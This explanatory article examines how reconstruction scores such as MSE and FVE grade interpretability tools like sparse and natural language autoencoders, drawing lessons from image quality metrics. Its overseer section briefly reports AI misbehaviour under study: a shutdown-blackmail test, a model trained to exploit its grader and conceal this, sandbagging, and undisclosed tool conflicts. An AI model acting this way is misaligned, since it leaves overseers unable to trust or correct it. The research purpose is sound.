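# Reconstruction scores as measures of interpretability, and how they mislead

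## What a reconstruction score measures and what it is taken to show

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model by examining the numbers it computes as well as the answers it gives. Many of their tools turn one internal state of a model into something smaller or easier to read, such as a short list of concepts or a paragraph of English. To grade such a tool, researchers often try to rebuild the original state from the tool's output alone and measure how close the copy comes. A reconstruction score is any number that expresses this closeness. Researchers commonly take a high score as a sign that the tool gives a good view of the model. Whether they are right matters most to overseers, the people or systems that must judge from evidence whether a model is safe to use.

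Overseers can learn much from a model's outputs and written reasoning, but that evidence is becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. To find that out, an investigator has to look at the model's internal states.

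### Activations and two tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of unlabeled numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

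A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives each dictionary entry, or latent, a strength, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for any one token. Someone then has to interpret each latent, usually from the passages that activate it most. Researchers hope that a latent matches a feature, a property or direction that the model itself represents.

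A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English where an SAE uses a dictionary. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs containing claims about the passage, such as that it concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Their reconstructor works from those paragraphs alone.

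### MSE and FVE

Write x for an activation, r for its reconstruction and m for the mean activation over a large sample of text. The mean squared error (MSE) is then

MSE = average of ‖x − r‖²

where ‖x − r‖² is the sum of the squared differences, coordinate by coordinate. (Some papers also divide by the number of coordinates.) Engineers have long graded compressed images with the same measure. On its own an MSE is hard to read, because doubling the size of every activation and its reconstruction quadruples it. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) solves this by comparing the error with the error of always guessing the mean:

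FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − r‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does no better than guessing the mean, and below 0 if it does worse. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained scored at least 0.65. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated typically started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8. For NLAs, the score measures only the direction of an activation, not its size, because the researchers rescale every activation to length one before comparing.

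Papers also report the same quantity as "explained variance" or R². The choice among similar scores makes little difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranked the SAEs in its benchmark by MSE, R² and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between original and reconstruction), and the MSE ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with each of the other two. Loss recovered, a different kind of score, measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it next to unexplained variance, which is one minus FVE.

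### Why researchers grade by rebuilding

Nobody has a reference list of what a given activation contains, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked a gold-standard way to assess a dictionary. Reconstruction offers a way around this because the rebuilt activation can be checked against the original.

The test is informative only if the middle stage is narrow, because a tool that copied the activation unchanged would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing. In an SAE, the middle stage is narrow because few latents are active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) spells out the usually unstated reasoning: with so few latents active, any latent that pointed the wrong way should badly damage the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction is a sign that the SAE has found the true features. In an NLA, the limit is the length of the text. Fraser-Taliente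 and colleagues allow under 500 tokens and take activations from longer passages, so the verbalizer cannot copy out everything the model has read.

Reconstruction scores are useful in practice because they need no labels. Other researchers train models to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with known answers, so their training data cover only the kinds of fact that someone can already establish. An NLA's explanations can mention things nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its NLA explanations had mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. This led the investigators to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

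Reconstruction scores also take only simple arithmetic to compute once the reconstruction exists. They need no human rater or second model as judge, so two laboratories with the same vectors will get the same number. Researchers can train on the scores directly, because a computer can evaluate the error millions of times and adjust the tool to reduce it.

There is evidence that better reconstruction can go with better tools. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low training loss (squared error plus a penalty on the latents' strengths) tended to have interpretable latents, but they called this training objective "only a proxy" for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests of how informative NLA explanations were, on three Claude models. Performance rose along with FVE during training, though some of the gains were small. On a classification test, for example,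 the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

### What an overseer asks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring can detect whether a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues an unsanctioned strategy. Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) gives a more specific list of questions, including whether a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) and whether its written reasoning produced its answer. Later sections return to four questions of this kind.

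- Does the model think someone is testing it? If so, its good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence about its behaviour in use. In one test Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".
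- Does it pursue a hidden aim? Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set automated auditors to investigate a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this from users.
- Why did it ignore a tool's result? A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool, which the investigators had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. That could be deception, or it could be a model sticking to an answer it had already computed; the investigators concluded the latter, and checked it with a second method.
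- What has the tool missed? Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and had no estimate of the total.

The first three questions each concern a particular model in a particular situation, often at a handful of tokens. FVE is an average over a large body of text, and about 95% of the text used for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data. This average can stay high even when the tool does badly on the few tokens that matter to an investigation. The fourth question is about what the error contains, but FVE measures only the error's total size.

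### From a high score to good oversight

To get from "this tool reconstructs activations well" to "this tool will help an overseer", one has to accept four premises.

1. If a decoder can rebuild something from the tool's output, the output retained it.
2. What the output retained includes what matters for the overseer's question.
3. The parts or words in the output mean what they appear to mean.
4. A reader can use them to answer the question.

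The first premise is close to a logical truth. A reconstructor that receives only the text has no other information about the particular activation, so any improvement over guessing the mean must come through the text. Researchers rely on this premise openly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports FVE "to quantify how much information a verbalization preserves", and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes reconstruction as a way to assess how much of the original state the language retains.

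A text can retain information about an activation without improving its reconstruction score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the best guess is still zero and its expected squared error is unchanged.

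The second premise goes beyond what the score measures. FVE measures how much the reconstruction misses, but not what it misses. The worked example below shows how much the missing content can vary for a given score, and the section on closeness in activation space and effect on the model tests the premise on language models.

The third premise can fail because a decoder needs only a consistent code, which need not be accurate when read as English. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "king" whenever the text concerned a treaty. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the substitution and rebuild the activation well, but a human reader would be misinformed. SAEs have a similar problem, since different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same vector. Two later sections cover tests of this premise, one on SAE latents and the other on NLA explanations that reconstruct well but are false.

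The fourth premise concerns a reader who did not train with the tool and has limited time. Lek and colleagues treat this as a separate matter, with separate scores for what a reader can recover from an explanation, whether the source text supports its claims, and how clearly it is written. The section on whether reconstruction scores rank tools by usefulness covers the evidence.

### A worked example

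Suppose an activation has just two directions, and its positions along them are unrelated. Its position along the first depends on the topic of the conversation and has a variance of 99. Its position along the second is +1 when the model represents the situation as a test and −1 when it does not. Each value occurs half the time, so the variance is 1. The total variance is 100, so FVE is 1 − (average squared error / 100).

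An overseer uses a reconstruction to judge whether the model represented the situation as a test. The table gives the result for four imaginary tools.

| What the tool does | Average squared error | FVE | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps topic exactly, drops the test direction | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Keeps topic exactly, reverses the test direction | 4 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Blurs topic, keeps the test direction exactly | 10 | 0.90 | 100% |
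| Drops topic, keeps the test direction exactly | 99 | 0.01 | 100% |

An overseer who chose a tool by its fraction of variance explained (FVE) would pass over both of the tools that work. The tool with the highest FVE leaves the overseer to guess, and the tool with the second highest gives the wrong answer every time.

Dropping any direction lowers the FVE by exactly that direction's share of the total variance. An FVE of 0.65 is therefore compatible with the complete loss of any direction that carries up to 35% of the variance, and an FVE of 0.99 with the loss of any that carries up to 1%. Variance is also a poor guide to how much information a direction carries. The test direction answers one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information. If the model encoded the same answer at a tenth of the size, the direction would still carry that bit, but dropping it would lower the FVE by only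 about 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

The numbers are invented, and independence is assumed for convenience. In practice tests may cluster in certain topics, and an overseer could then do somewhat better than chance by inferring from the topic, but still without seeing what the model represented. How often real tools lose small directions that matter is an empirical question, but two studies from neighbouring areas suggest that the loss is a practical concern. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used R² to measure how much of a layer's input can be recovered from its output. In simple cases where the true information could be computed, R² tracked it closely when the decoder was optimal (a rank correlation of 0.97) and less closely when the decoder was restricted. R² also gave high-variance directions more weight than a measure of information does.

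*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) is closer to the overseer's position because it measures what a representation retains about a decision. It compared four layers of a model by how well SAEs reconstructed them and by how much a fixed number of selected latents retained about which action was best. A layer could be reconstructed better than another while its selected latents retained less about the best action.

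## Squared error, structural similarity and what people see

Engineers who compress and restore photographs have used reconstruction scores for far longer than interpretability researchers. They also compare a copy with an original, and they also began with squared error. But they usually care about how the copy looks, and they can find that out by asking people. Decades of comparing squared error with human judgment have shown fairly well when the two agree.

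### How researchers test an image metric

An image metric is a formula that takes an original picture and an altered copy and returns a number. To test one, researchers ask people to rate many altered pictures and check whether the metric's values follow the ratings. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, compressed 29 colour photographs to different degrees with two common methods, JPEG and JPEG2000, which gave them 344 images. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a continuous scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". Some people rate more harshly than others, so the researchers standardised each person's ratings before averaging them for each image to get its mean opinion score.

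Researchers usually measure agreement between a metric and human raters with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They often also fit an S-shaped curve that converts metric values into predicted ratings, then measure the prediction error.

Rating scales are too coarse to separate images that all look good. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, therefore used data from a test in which participants compared two compressed versions of a photograph with the original and picked the worse one. Some trials made small faults easier to see by doubling the image size and the compression errors, and by flickering between the original and the copy. The choices place each image on a scale of just noticeable differences (JNDs),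 where a typical viewer has a 50% chance of noticing a difference of one unit. The data cover 300 images, made by compressing five photographs with six methods at ten levels each.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues point out that people score the same image differently when given different instructions. But people can't rate copies of activations the way they rate images, because nobody can look at two vectors of several thousand numbers and say which is the better copy of a third. Interpretability researchers have to use another standard, such as the model's behaviour.

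### PSNR and pictures with equal error

For an ordinary greyscale image, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the MSE is an average per pixel. Engineers usually quote it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. *Image metrics*, a chapter of a textbook on computational photography, gives 30 to 40 dB as a rough range for decent results. PSNR ranks any set of 8-bit images exactly as MSE does, so it has the same flaws.

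Wang and Bovik (2009) give the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Mean Squared Error*. They altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways and adjusted the strength of six of the changes until the copies had nearly the same MSE, with a PSNR of about 23 dB. The last column of the table gives the copies' scores on structural similarity (SSIM), a metric explained below, on which identical images score 1.

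| Change to the photograph | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shifted | 309 | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretched | 306 | 0.928 |
| Scattered extreme pixels | 313 | 0.730 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 |
| Random noise on every pixel | 309 | 0.576 |

The brighter copy looks almost as good as the original, while the compressed and blurred copies look badly degraded. MSE can also be high when the loss of visible quality is negligible. Shifting the whole picture slightly to one side gave an MSE of about 870, nearly three times that of the compressed and blurred copies.

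An image with N pixels can be treated as a point in a space with N dimensions. All copies with the same MSE then lie on a sphere around the original, because MSE depends only on how far a copy is from the original, not in which direction. To explore one such sphere, Wang and colleagues started with a noisy picture of a boat, which had an SSIM of 0.30, and had a computer change it step by step to raise or lower SSIM while keeping the MSE at 2,500. The highest SSIM the search reached was 0.93, in a picture that preserved the boat's structure well. The lowest was −0.54, in a picture where light and dark had swapped places in some parts.

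### What squared error assumes

Wang and Bovik trace these failures to four assumptions, usually unstated, that people make when they grade images by MSE. For each assumption, they made a pair of pictures that shows it failing.

- The arrangement of the pixels does not matter. If someone shuffles the original and the copy in the same way, the MSE stays the same. Wang and Bovik added noise to a photograph, then sorted the pixels by brightness and moved the noisy pixels to match. The noise was much more obvious in the sorted version.
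- The relationship between the error and the picture does not matter. They added one error pattern to two photographs. It closely followed the content of the first and did much more visible damage to the second.
- The sign of the error does not matter. Adding a constant to every pixel makes a picture brighter. Adding or subtracting the same constant at random covers it in noise. The MSE was 400 both times, but SSIM was 0.982 for the first and 0.403 for the second.
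- Every pixel matters equally. Evenly spread noise was severe on a smooth face and almost invisible in areas with a busy texture.

Activations have no direct counterpart to a blurred edge, because neighbouring coordinates of an activation have no special connection, whereas neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. But squared error on activations, as on images, treats all directions alike, whatever the model uses them for. The section on closeness in activation space describes experiments that move activations equally far in different directions and measure how much the model's output changes.

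### The SSIM formula

Wang and colleagues proposed structural similarity (SSIM) as a replacement for squared error. They reasoned that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of objects, which does not depend on the lighting, so a good metric should separate changes in brightness and contrast from changes in the pattern.

SSIM compares small windows at the same place in the two images. Write x for the window in the original and y for the one in the copy. Let μx and μy be their average brightnesses, σx and σy their standard deviations (a measure of contrast), and σxy their covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. SSIM is the product of three terms:

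luminance = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The luminance term equals 1 when the averages match and falls as they move apart. It depends mainly on the ratio between them, which Wang and colleagues note is broadly consistent with Weber's law, which holds that people notice relative changes in brightness rather than absolute ones. The contrast term compares standard deviations in the same way. The structure term is close to the ordinary correlation between the two windows, so it can be negative if the copy is light where the original is dark.

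The constants prevent division by values near zero. For pixels from 0 to 255, the standard choices are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ = C₂/2. In the 2004 version, the window is 11 pixels wide and gives more weight to its centre. It moves across the image one pixel at a time to produce a map of local scores, and people quote the map's average as "the SSIM". Popular programs differ in several of these choices, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares their effects.

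### Two copies of one patch

A patch of four pixels has the values 100, 120, 100 and 120. Treated as a single window, it has a mean of 110 and a variance of 100 (dividing by four, not three). One copy of the patch is brighter by 10 at every pixel, and another has lost its stripes and is 110 everywhere.

| | Brightened | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 110, 130, 110, 130 | 110, 110, 110, 110 |
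| MSE | 100 | 100 |
| PSNR | 28.1 dB | 28.1 dB |
| Luminance term | 0.996 | 1 |
| Contrast term | 1 | 0.369 |
| Structure term | 1 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.996 | 0.369 |

Every pixel is off by exactly 10 in both copies, so the copies have the same MSE and PSNR. SSIM ranks them in the order most people would.

The flattened copy has no pattern left, but its structure term is a perfect 1, because the covariance and the copy's standard deviation are both zero and the term reduces to C₃/C₃. The whole penalty comes from the contrast term, and its size depends on C₂. Brightening a patch by a fixed amount also lowers SSIM more when the original is darker. If the original patch is 0, 20, 0, 20 and the copy is again brighter by 10, the MSE is still 100 but SSIM drops from 0.996 to 0.80.

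### How different SSIM is from squared error

In *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*, Dosselmann and Yang (2009) argued that SSIM is much closer to MSE than its reputation suggests. They took 15 standard test photographs and made five sets of ten damaged copies of each, using noise, blur, compression, sharpening and coarser grey levels. They then ranked the copies within each of the 75 sets by MSE and again by SSIM. The average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.64. Where the metrics disagreed, MSE tended to penalise noise more than SSIM did, and blur less.

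They also reversed the equal-MSE demonstration, using five damaged copies of one photograph that all had an SSIM between 0.45 and 0.50. In their judgment, the two noisy copies looked better than the blurred and compressed ones. They thought the Einstein picture was a special case that depended on including shifts in brightness and contrast, which SSIM handles well by design. That is a fair point, but none of their own 75 sets included such a shift, so their experiment left out the changes on which the two metrics differ most.

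Algebra explains much of the agreement. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, describe a derivation by Horé and Ziou that starts from an identity for the MSE within a window:

MSE = (μx − μy)² + σx² + σy² − 2σxy

These are the same means, variances and covariance that go into SSIM. If the two means are equal and the constants are zero, SSIM simplifies to

SSIM = 2σxy / (σx² + σy²) = 1 − MSE / (σx² + σy²)

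In other words, it is the squared error relative to the contrast in the window. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) has much the same form. Horé and Ziou concluded that for distortions other than brightness shifts, SSIM without its constants behaves much like PSNR. Martini's *Measuring objective image and video quality* reaches a similar conclusion for JPEG-style compression, where SSIM is in many cases a version of PSNR that accounts for the picture's content.

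SSIM still adds something to MSE. Dosselmann and Yang derived formulas that convert each metric into the other with close results. For one compressed image, they recovered an MSE of 198 from the SSIM, against a true value of 205. But their formulas also require the means and sums of squares of every window, and SSIM differs from MSE in dividing by these quantities. They also dropped SSIM's constants, arguing that these have nothing to do with assessing quality, but human ratings suggest that the constants matter. SSIM's predecessor, the universal quality index, is essentially SSIM with the constants set to zero. On the 300 images used by Mohammadi and colleagues, its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for SSIM. Wang and colleagues had already found that the older index was unstable in nearly flat areas.

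### Where SSIM disagrees with the eye

SSIM is itself too sensitive to small shifts. Wang and Bovik's sideways-shifted copies of the Einstein photograph looked fine but had an SSIM of only 0.40, well below the 0.58 of the copy ruined by JPEG. They call this a drawback and recommend a variant that tolerates small movements, on which the shifted copies scored 0.93.

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller went looking for more failures by working out where each term reaches its extremes.

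- Dark areas. A white image and one that is two grey levels darker have an SSIM above 0.999. A black image and one that is two levels lighter are just as hard to tell apart, but the formula gives 0.62. By grey level 26, a tenth of the way to white, the score against black has fallen to about 0.01, so nearly the whole range of brightness shares the bottom of the scale.
- Fine patterns. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels can look like plain grey from a normal distance. Comparing it with plain mid-grey gives 0.0036. Comparing it with the same checkerboard in reverse gives −0.996, close to the lowest possible score, for two images that a viewer may be unable to tell apart.
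- Colour. SSIM normally works on a greyscale version of the image. The researchers made pairs of plainly different colours with an SSIM of about 0.99.
- Size. They compared a smooth gradient from dark to light with its mirror image. The structure term was 0.86 at 256 × 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 × 64 and −0.90 at 16 × 16, although the same error should be less noticeable in a smaller area.

Some variants of SSIM raise the structure term to a fractional power. When that term is negative, the result is not a real number, and many programs return an error value.

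Most of these cases are artificial, and Nilsson and Akenine-Möller judged them by eye on a calibrated monitor instead of recruiting raters. They accept that SSIM often finds the differences people see, but they found similar errors in realistic pictures. In one, SSIM gave a lower score to faint text that most people would miss than to an obvious change in the brightness of the moon's surface.

### Testing 34 metrics like human observers

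Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) made this kind of testing systematic in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*. They argue that correlations with ratings give little insight into why a metric does well or badly, so they tested 34 metrics with versions of the experiments that vision scientists use on people.

In a detection experiment, a person sees a plain field and the same field with a faint patch of stripes, and has to say which has the stripes. Hammou and colleagues gave each metric such pairs of images, with stripes of many widths and contrasts, and recorded its output. If a metric matches human vision, stripes that people find equally hard to detect should produce about the same output. An alignment score summarises how well this holds, with 1 as the ideal.

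People see stripes of medium width best, at about two to four cycles per degree of the visual field. SSIM responds most strongly to very fine stripes and too weakly to medium ones, and its alignment score was only 0.062. PSNR, which responds equally to all widths, scored 0.428. Multi-scale SSIM, which repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller versions of the image, corrects much of SSIM's bias and scored 0.682. ColorVideoVDP scored highest, at 0.89, but this result is partly circular because the metric contains the same model of human sensitivity that supplied the reference values.

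A second experiment examined masking, in which a busy background hides a faint pattern. Neither SSIM nor PSNR showed much sign of it, although Wang and colleagues had said that SSIM's contrast term was consistent with masking. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller suggest that SSIM largely missed the effect because masking happens between a pattern and its background within one image, while the contrast term compares two separate images. Some learned metrics, which compare a neural network's internal representations of the images, did much better without any training on masking.

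No metric passed every test. When stripes are faint, people see those of medium width as stronger than narrower or wider ones, but at high contrast, stripes of all widths look about equally strong. None of the metrics reproduced this change.

SSIM still predicts human ratings of image quality better than PSNR does. Of the 27 metrics that Mohammadi and colleagues compared, SSIM had the seventh-highest rank correlation with human judgments, at 0.911, and PSNR was fifth from the bottom, at 0.812. By contrast, a metric called FLIP came second in the detection experiment of Hammou and colleagues but second to last in the comparison with ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues say that doing well on tests of basic vision may be neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well in an application. A metric can predict ratings of compressed photographs without responding to patterns as the eye does, and in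 that case there is no reason to expect it to predict ratings of other kinds of image.

### What can be said for squared error

MSE often ranks images well when they differ only in the amount of one kind of damage. Wang and colleagues note that many metrics behave consistently on copies of one original with one type of distortion, but become much less reliable across originals and distortion types. The picture of the sphere suggests why. Blurring a photograph more and more moves it along one path away from the original, so the distance is a good measure of the damage. Noise moves it along another path, and equal distances on the two paths need not look equally bad. Consistent with this, when Dosselmann and Yang plotted SSIM against MSE for 250 damaged copies of one photograph, each type of damage formed its own curve.

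If the same holds for activations, FVE should be most trustworthy for comparing versions of one tool and least trustworthy for comparing tools that fail in different ways, such as a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were comparing versions of one tool when they found that other measures improved along with FVE during training.

Simple error measures can also perform fairly well on a test set that mixes several kinds of damage. HDR-VDP's *Comparison of quality metrics for the LIVE database* covers blur, noise, two kinds of compression and transmission errors. In that comparison, a variant of PSNR that works on frequency components had a rank correlation of 0.929 with people's ratings, slightly below the 0.949 of multi-scale SSIM.

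However, a single correlation can hide how a measure's performance varies with the severity of the damage. Mohammadi and colleagues split their images at one JND, roughly the point where damage becomes visible. The rank correlation for PSNR was 0.784 below that point but only 0.400 above it, and for SSIM it was 0.864 and 0.704. Some drop is normal when the range is narrower, but much of PSNR's overall correlation of 0.812 came from telling slightly damaged images from badly damaged ones. The choice of statistic also matters. When the researchers divided each prediction error by the uncertainty in the human score, PSNR rose to third place out of 27 and SSIM fell to sixteenth. They attribute PSNR's rise to its reliability, since it contains no model of perception that could fail on an unusual image.

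MSE is still used mainly because it is practical. Wang and Bovik point out that it has no settings to choose, takes very little computation, and lets errors from independent sources be added together. It is also smooth and convex, so for many problems a computer can find the best solution directly, without getting stuck on one that is merely good. They add that Gauss, who introduced the measure, remarked that it was both convenient and arbitrary.

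MSE is convenient, but when engineers use it to build a system as well as to grade it, the results can look worse. Wang and Bovik give the example of two filters used to restore a very blurred and noisy photograph. One was the best possible linear filter by MSE, and the other was the best by a version of SSIM. The first had the lower MSE (1,064 against 1,116), and the second had the higher SSIM score (0.38 against 0.35). Wang and Bovik found the second result crisper and more detailed, even though its MSE was about 5% higher.

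## Learned perceptual metrics and what happens when they are optimised

Wang and Bovik's restoration example suggests improving image software by finding a metric that agrees with people more closely than MSE does, then training the software to score well on it. Researchers have made good progress in finding such metrics by building them out of neural networks, but training software to score well on them has gone less well. The reasons matter for interpretability because researchers train tools such as NLAs directly on a reconstruction score.

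### How LPIPS works

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), now a standard metric. LPIPS starts from a neural network that already classifies photographs, such as AlexNet. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. The entries in the list, called channels, respond to different visual patterns. These activations are much like those of a language model.

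To compare an original x with a copy x₀, LPIPS takes four steps.

1. It runs both images through the network and records the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet).
2. At each position, it rescales the list of channel values to length one, so that only the direction of the list counts.
3. It subtracts the copy's values from the original's and multiplies each channel's difference by a weight for that channel.
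4. It squares the results, adds them up over the channels, averages over the positions and adds up the layers.

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y₀ₗ)‖²

Here yₗ and y₀ₗ are the rescaled activations of the two images at layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the grid. The inner sum runs over the grid's positions, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. LPIPS is a squared error between activations instead of pixels, so identical images have a distance of 0.

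The weights come from people's choices. The researchers damaged small patches of photographs in hundreds of ways, including noise, blur, warping and processing by neural networks. They showed online workers an original patch with two damaged copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. The training data contain about 151,000 of these sets, with two answers for each. A small additional network predicts the choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The classifier stays fixed, so the AlexNet version has only 1,152 weights to learn. About half of them ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% in the last.

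### Agreement with people

On each test example, a metric's score is the share of people who made the same choice. If four out of five people pick the first copy, a metric that also picks it scores 80%, while a person scores 68% on average, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The average human score is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper limit. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| | All six test sets | Outputs of real image software |
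|---|---|---|
| Squared error (same order as PSNR) | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| AlexNet, all channels weighted equally | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| Another person | 73.9% | 69.5% |

LPIPS agrees with human judgements more often than squared error does, closing about 60% of the gap between squared error and another person. Most of this gain comes from the classifier's training, since the weights learned from human choices added only 0.3 percentage points of agreement on the outputs of real software. Networks trained on unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles, did about as well as the classifiers.

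Zhang and colleagues also trained all of AlexNet on the human choices, not just the weights on top. Agreement with people on the kinds of damage used in training rose to 80.6%, close to the 82.6% agreement between people. On images produced by real software it fell to 64.3%, so fitting the training judgments more closely had made the metric slightly worse on new images than it was before any human choices were used.

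LPIPS also matches some parts of human vision much better than others. In tests by Hammou and colleagues, the AlexNet version had an alignment score of 0.88 for one form of masking, compared with 0.48 for SSIM. For faint stripes on a plain background, it scored 0.39, slightly worse than PSNR.

### What later metrics changed

A photograph of a lawn looks much the same if someone swaps one patch of grass for another, but LPIPS compares activations position by position and can give the swap a large distance. Deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS) tolerates such swaps. It computes each channel's mean over the whole image and the covariance between the two images, then puts these into formulas like those in SSIM. On a texture test set made by the team behind DISTS, the metric had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, against 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.23 for PSNR.

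Other researchers changed what counts as similar. Zhang and colleagues had already asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. DreamSim aims at similarities in features such as layout and pose, which lie between fine texture and overall meaning. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) lets the user name the relevant aspect in words, such as the main subject or the background. *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) is trained on data that reflect the preferences of machine-vision systems, for images that only software will process.

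Another line of work reduces the need for human ratings. *MILO* (2025) presents a metric trained without large human-labelled datasets and also meant to serve as a training target. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, use only unlabelled images. They train a network to remove noise from photographs. To measure the distance between two images, they add noise of many strengths to both and compare the network's errors on each. They report that the resulting metric matches or beats metrics trained on human judgments.

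When the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, their metric equals the Mahalanobis distance. For uncorrelated directions, this divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction, so small but unusual differences count for more than they do in squared error. Of the four imaginary tools in the first section, the one that blurs the topic and keeps the test direction gets an average squared distance of 0.1. The tool that reverses the test direction gets 4, which correctly puts it last. But dividing by variance makes all directions count equally, regardless of which ones the overseer needs. The tool that drops the test direction and the tool that drops the topic therefore both get 1, although only the second lets an overseer answer the question.

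### Convincing textures with the wrong details

Super-resolution software turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. Much of it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The first network learns to fool the discriminator, and its outputs tend to have convincing textures whose details differ from the original's.

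Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, tested metrics on such images. They made 116 altered versions of each of 250 photograph patches, about 29,000 images in total. Some versions had ordinary damage, and others came from many restoration programs, including 19 based on GANs. People made 1.13 million choices between pairs of images, which the researchers converted into ratings with the Elo system used in chess.

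Every metric tested agreed less with human judgments on GAN-based super-resolution than on super-resolution models trained for high PSNR. The rank correlation with human judgments fell from 0.55 to 0.28 for PSNR, from 0.69 to 0.34 for SSIM, from 0.68 to 0.49 for LPIPS, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for DISTS. The best metric overall, a learned one called PieAPP, reached about 0.71 on the full collection, compared with about 0.90 on TID2013, an older collection of artificially damaged images.

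Part of the cause is that people tolerate small shifts in textures and edges, while most metrics require the two images to line up. When the researchers made LPIPS less sensitive to small shifts, its correlation on the GAN images rose from 0.49 to 0.51, so misalignment may explain some of the problem, but this change did not solve it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite similar findings for compression, where metrics that match human judgments on older methods such as JPEG often fail on neural methods.

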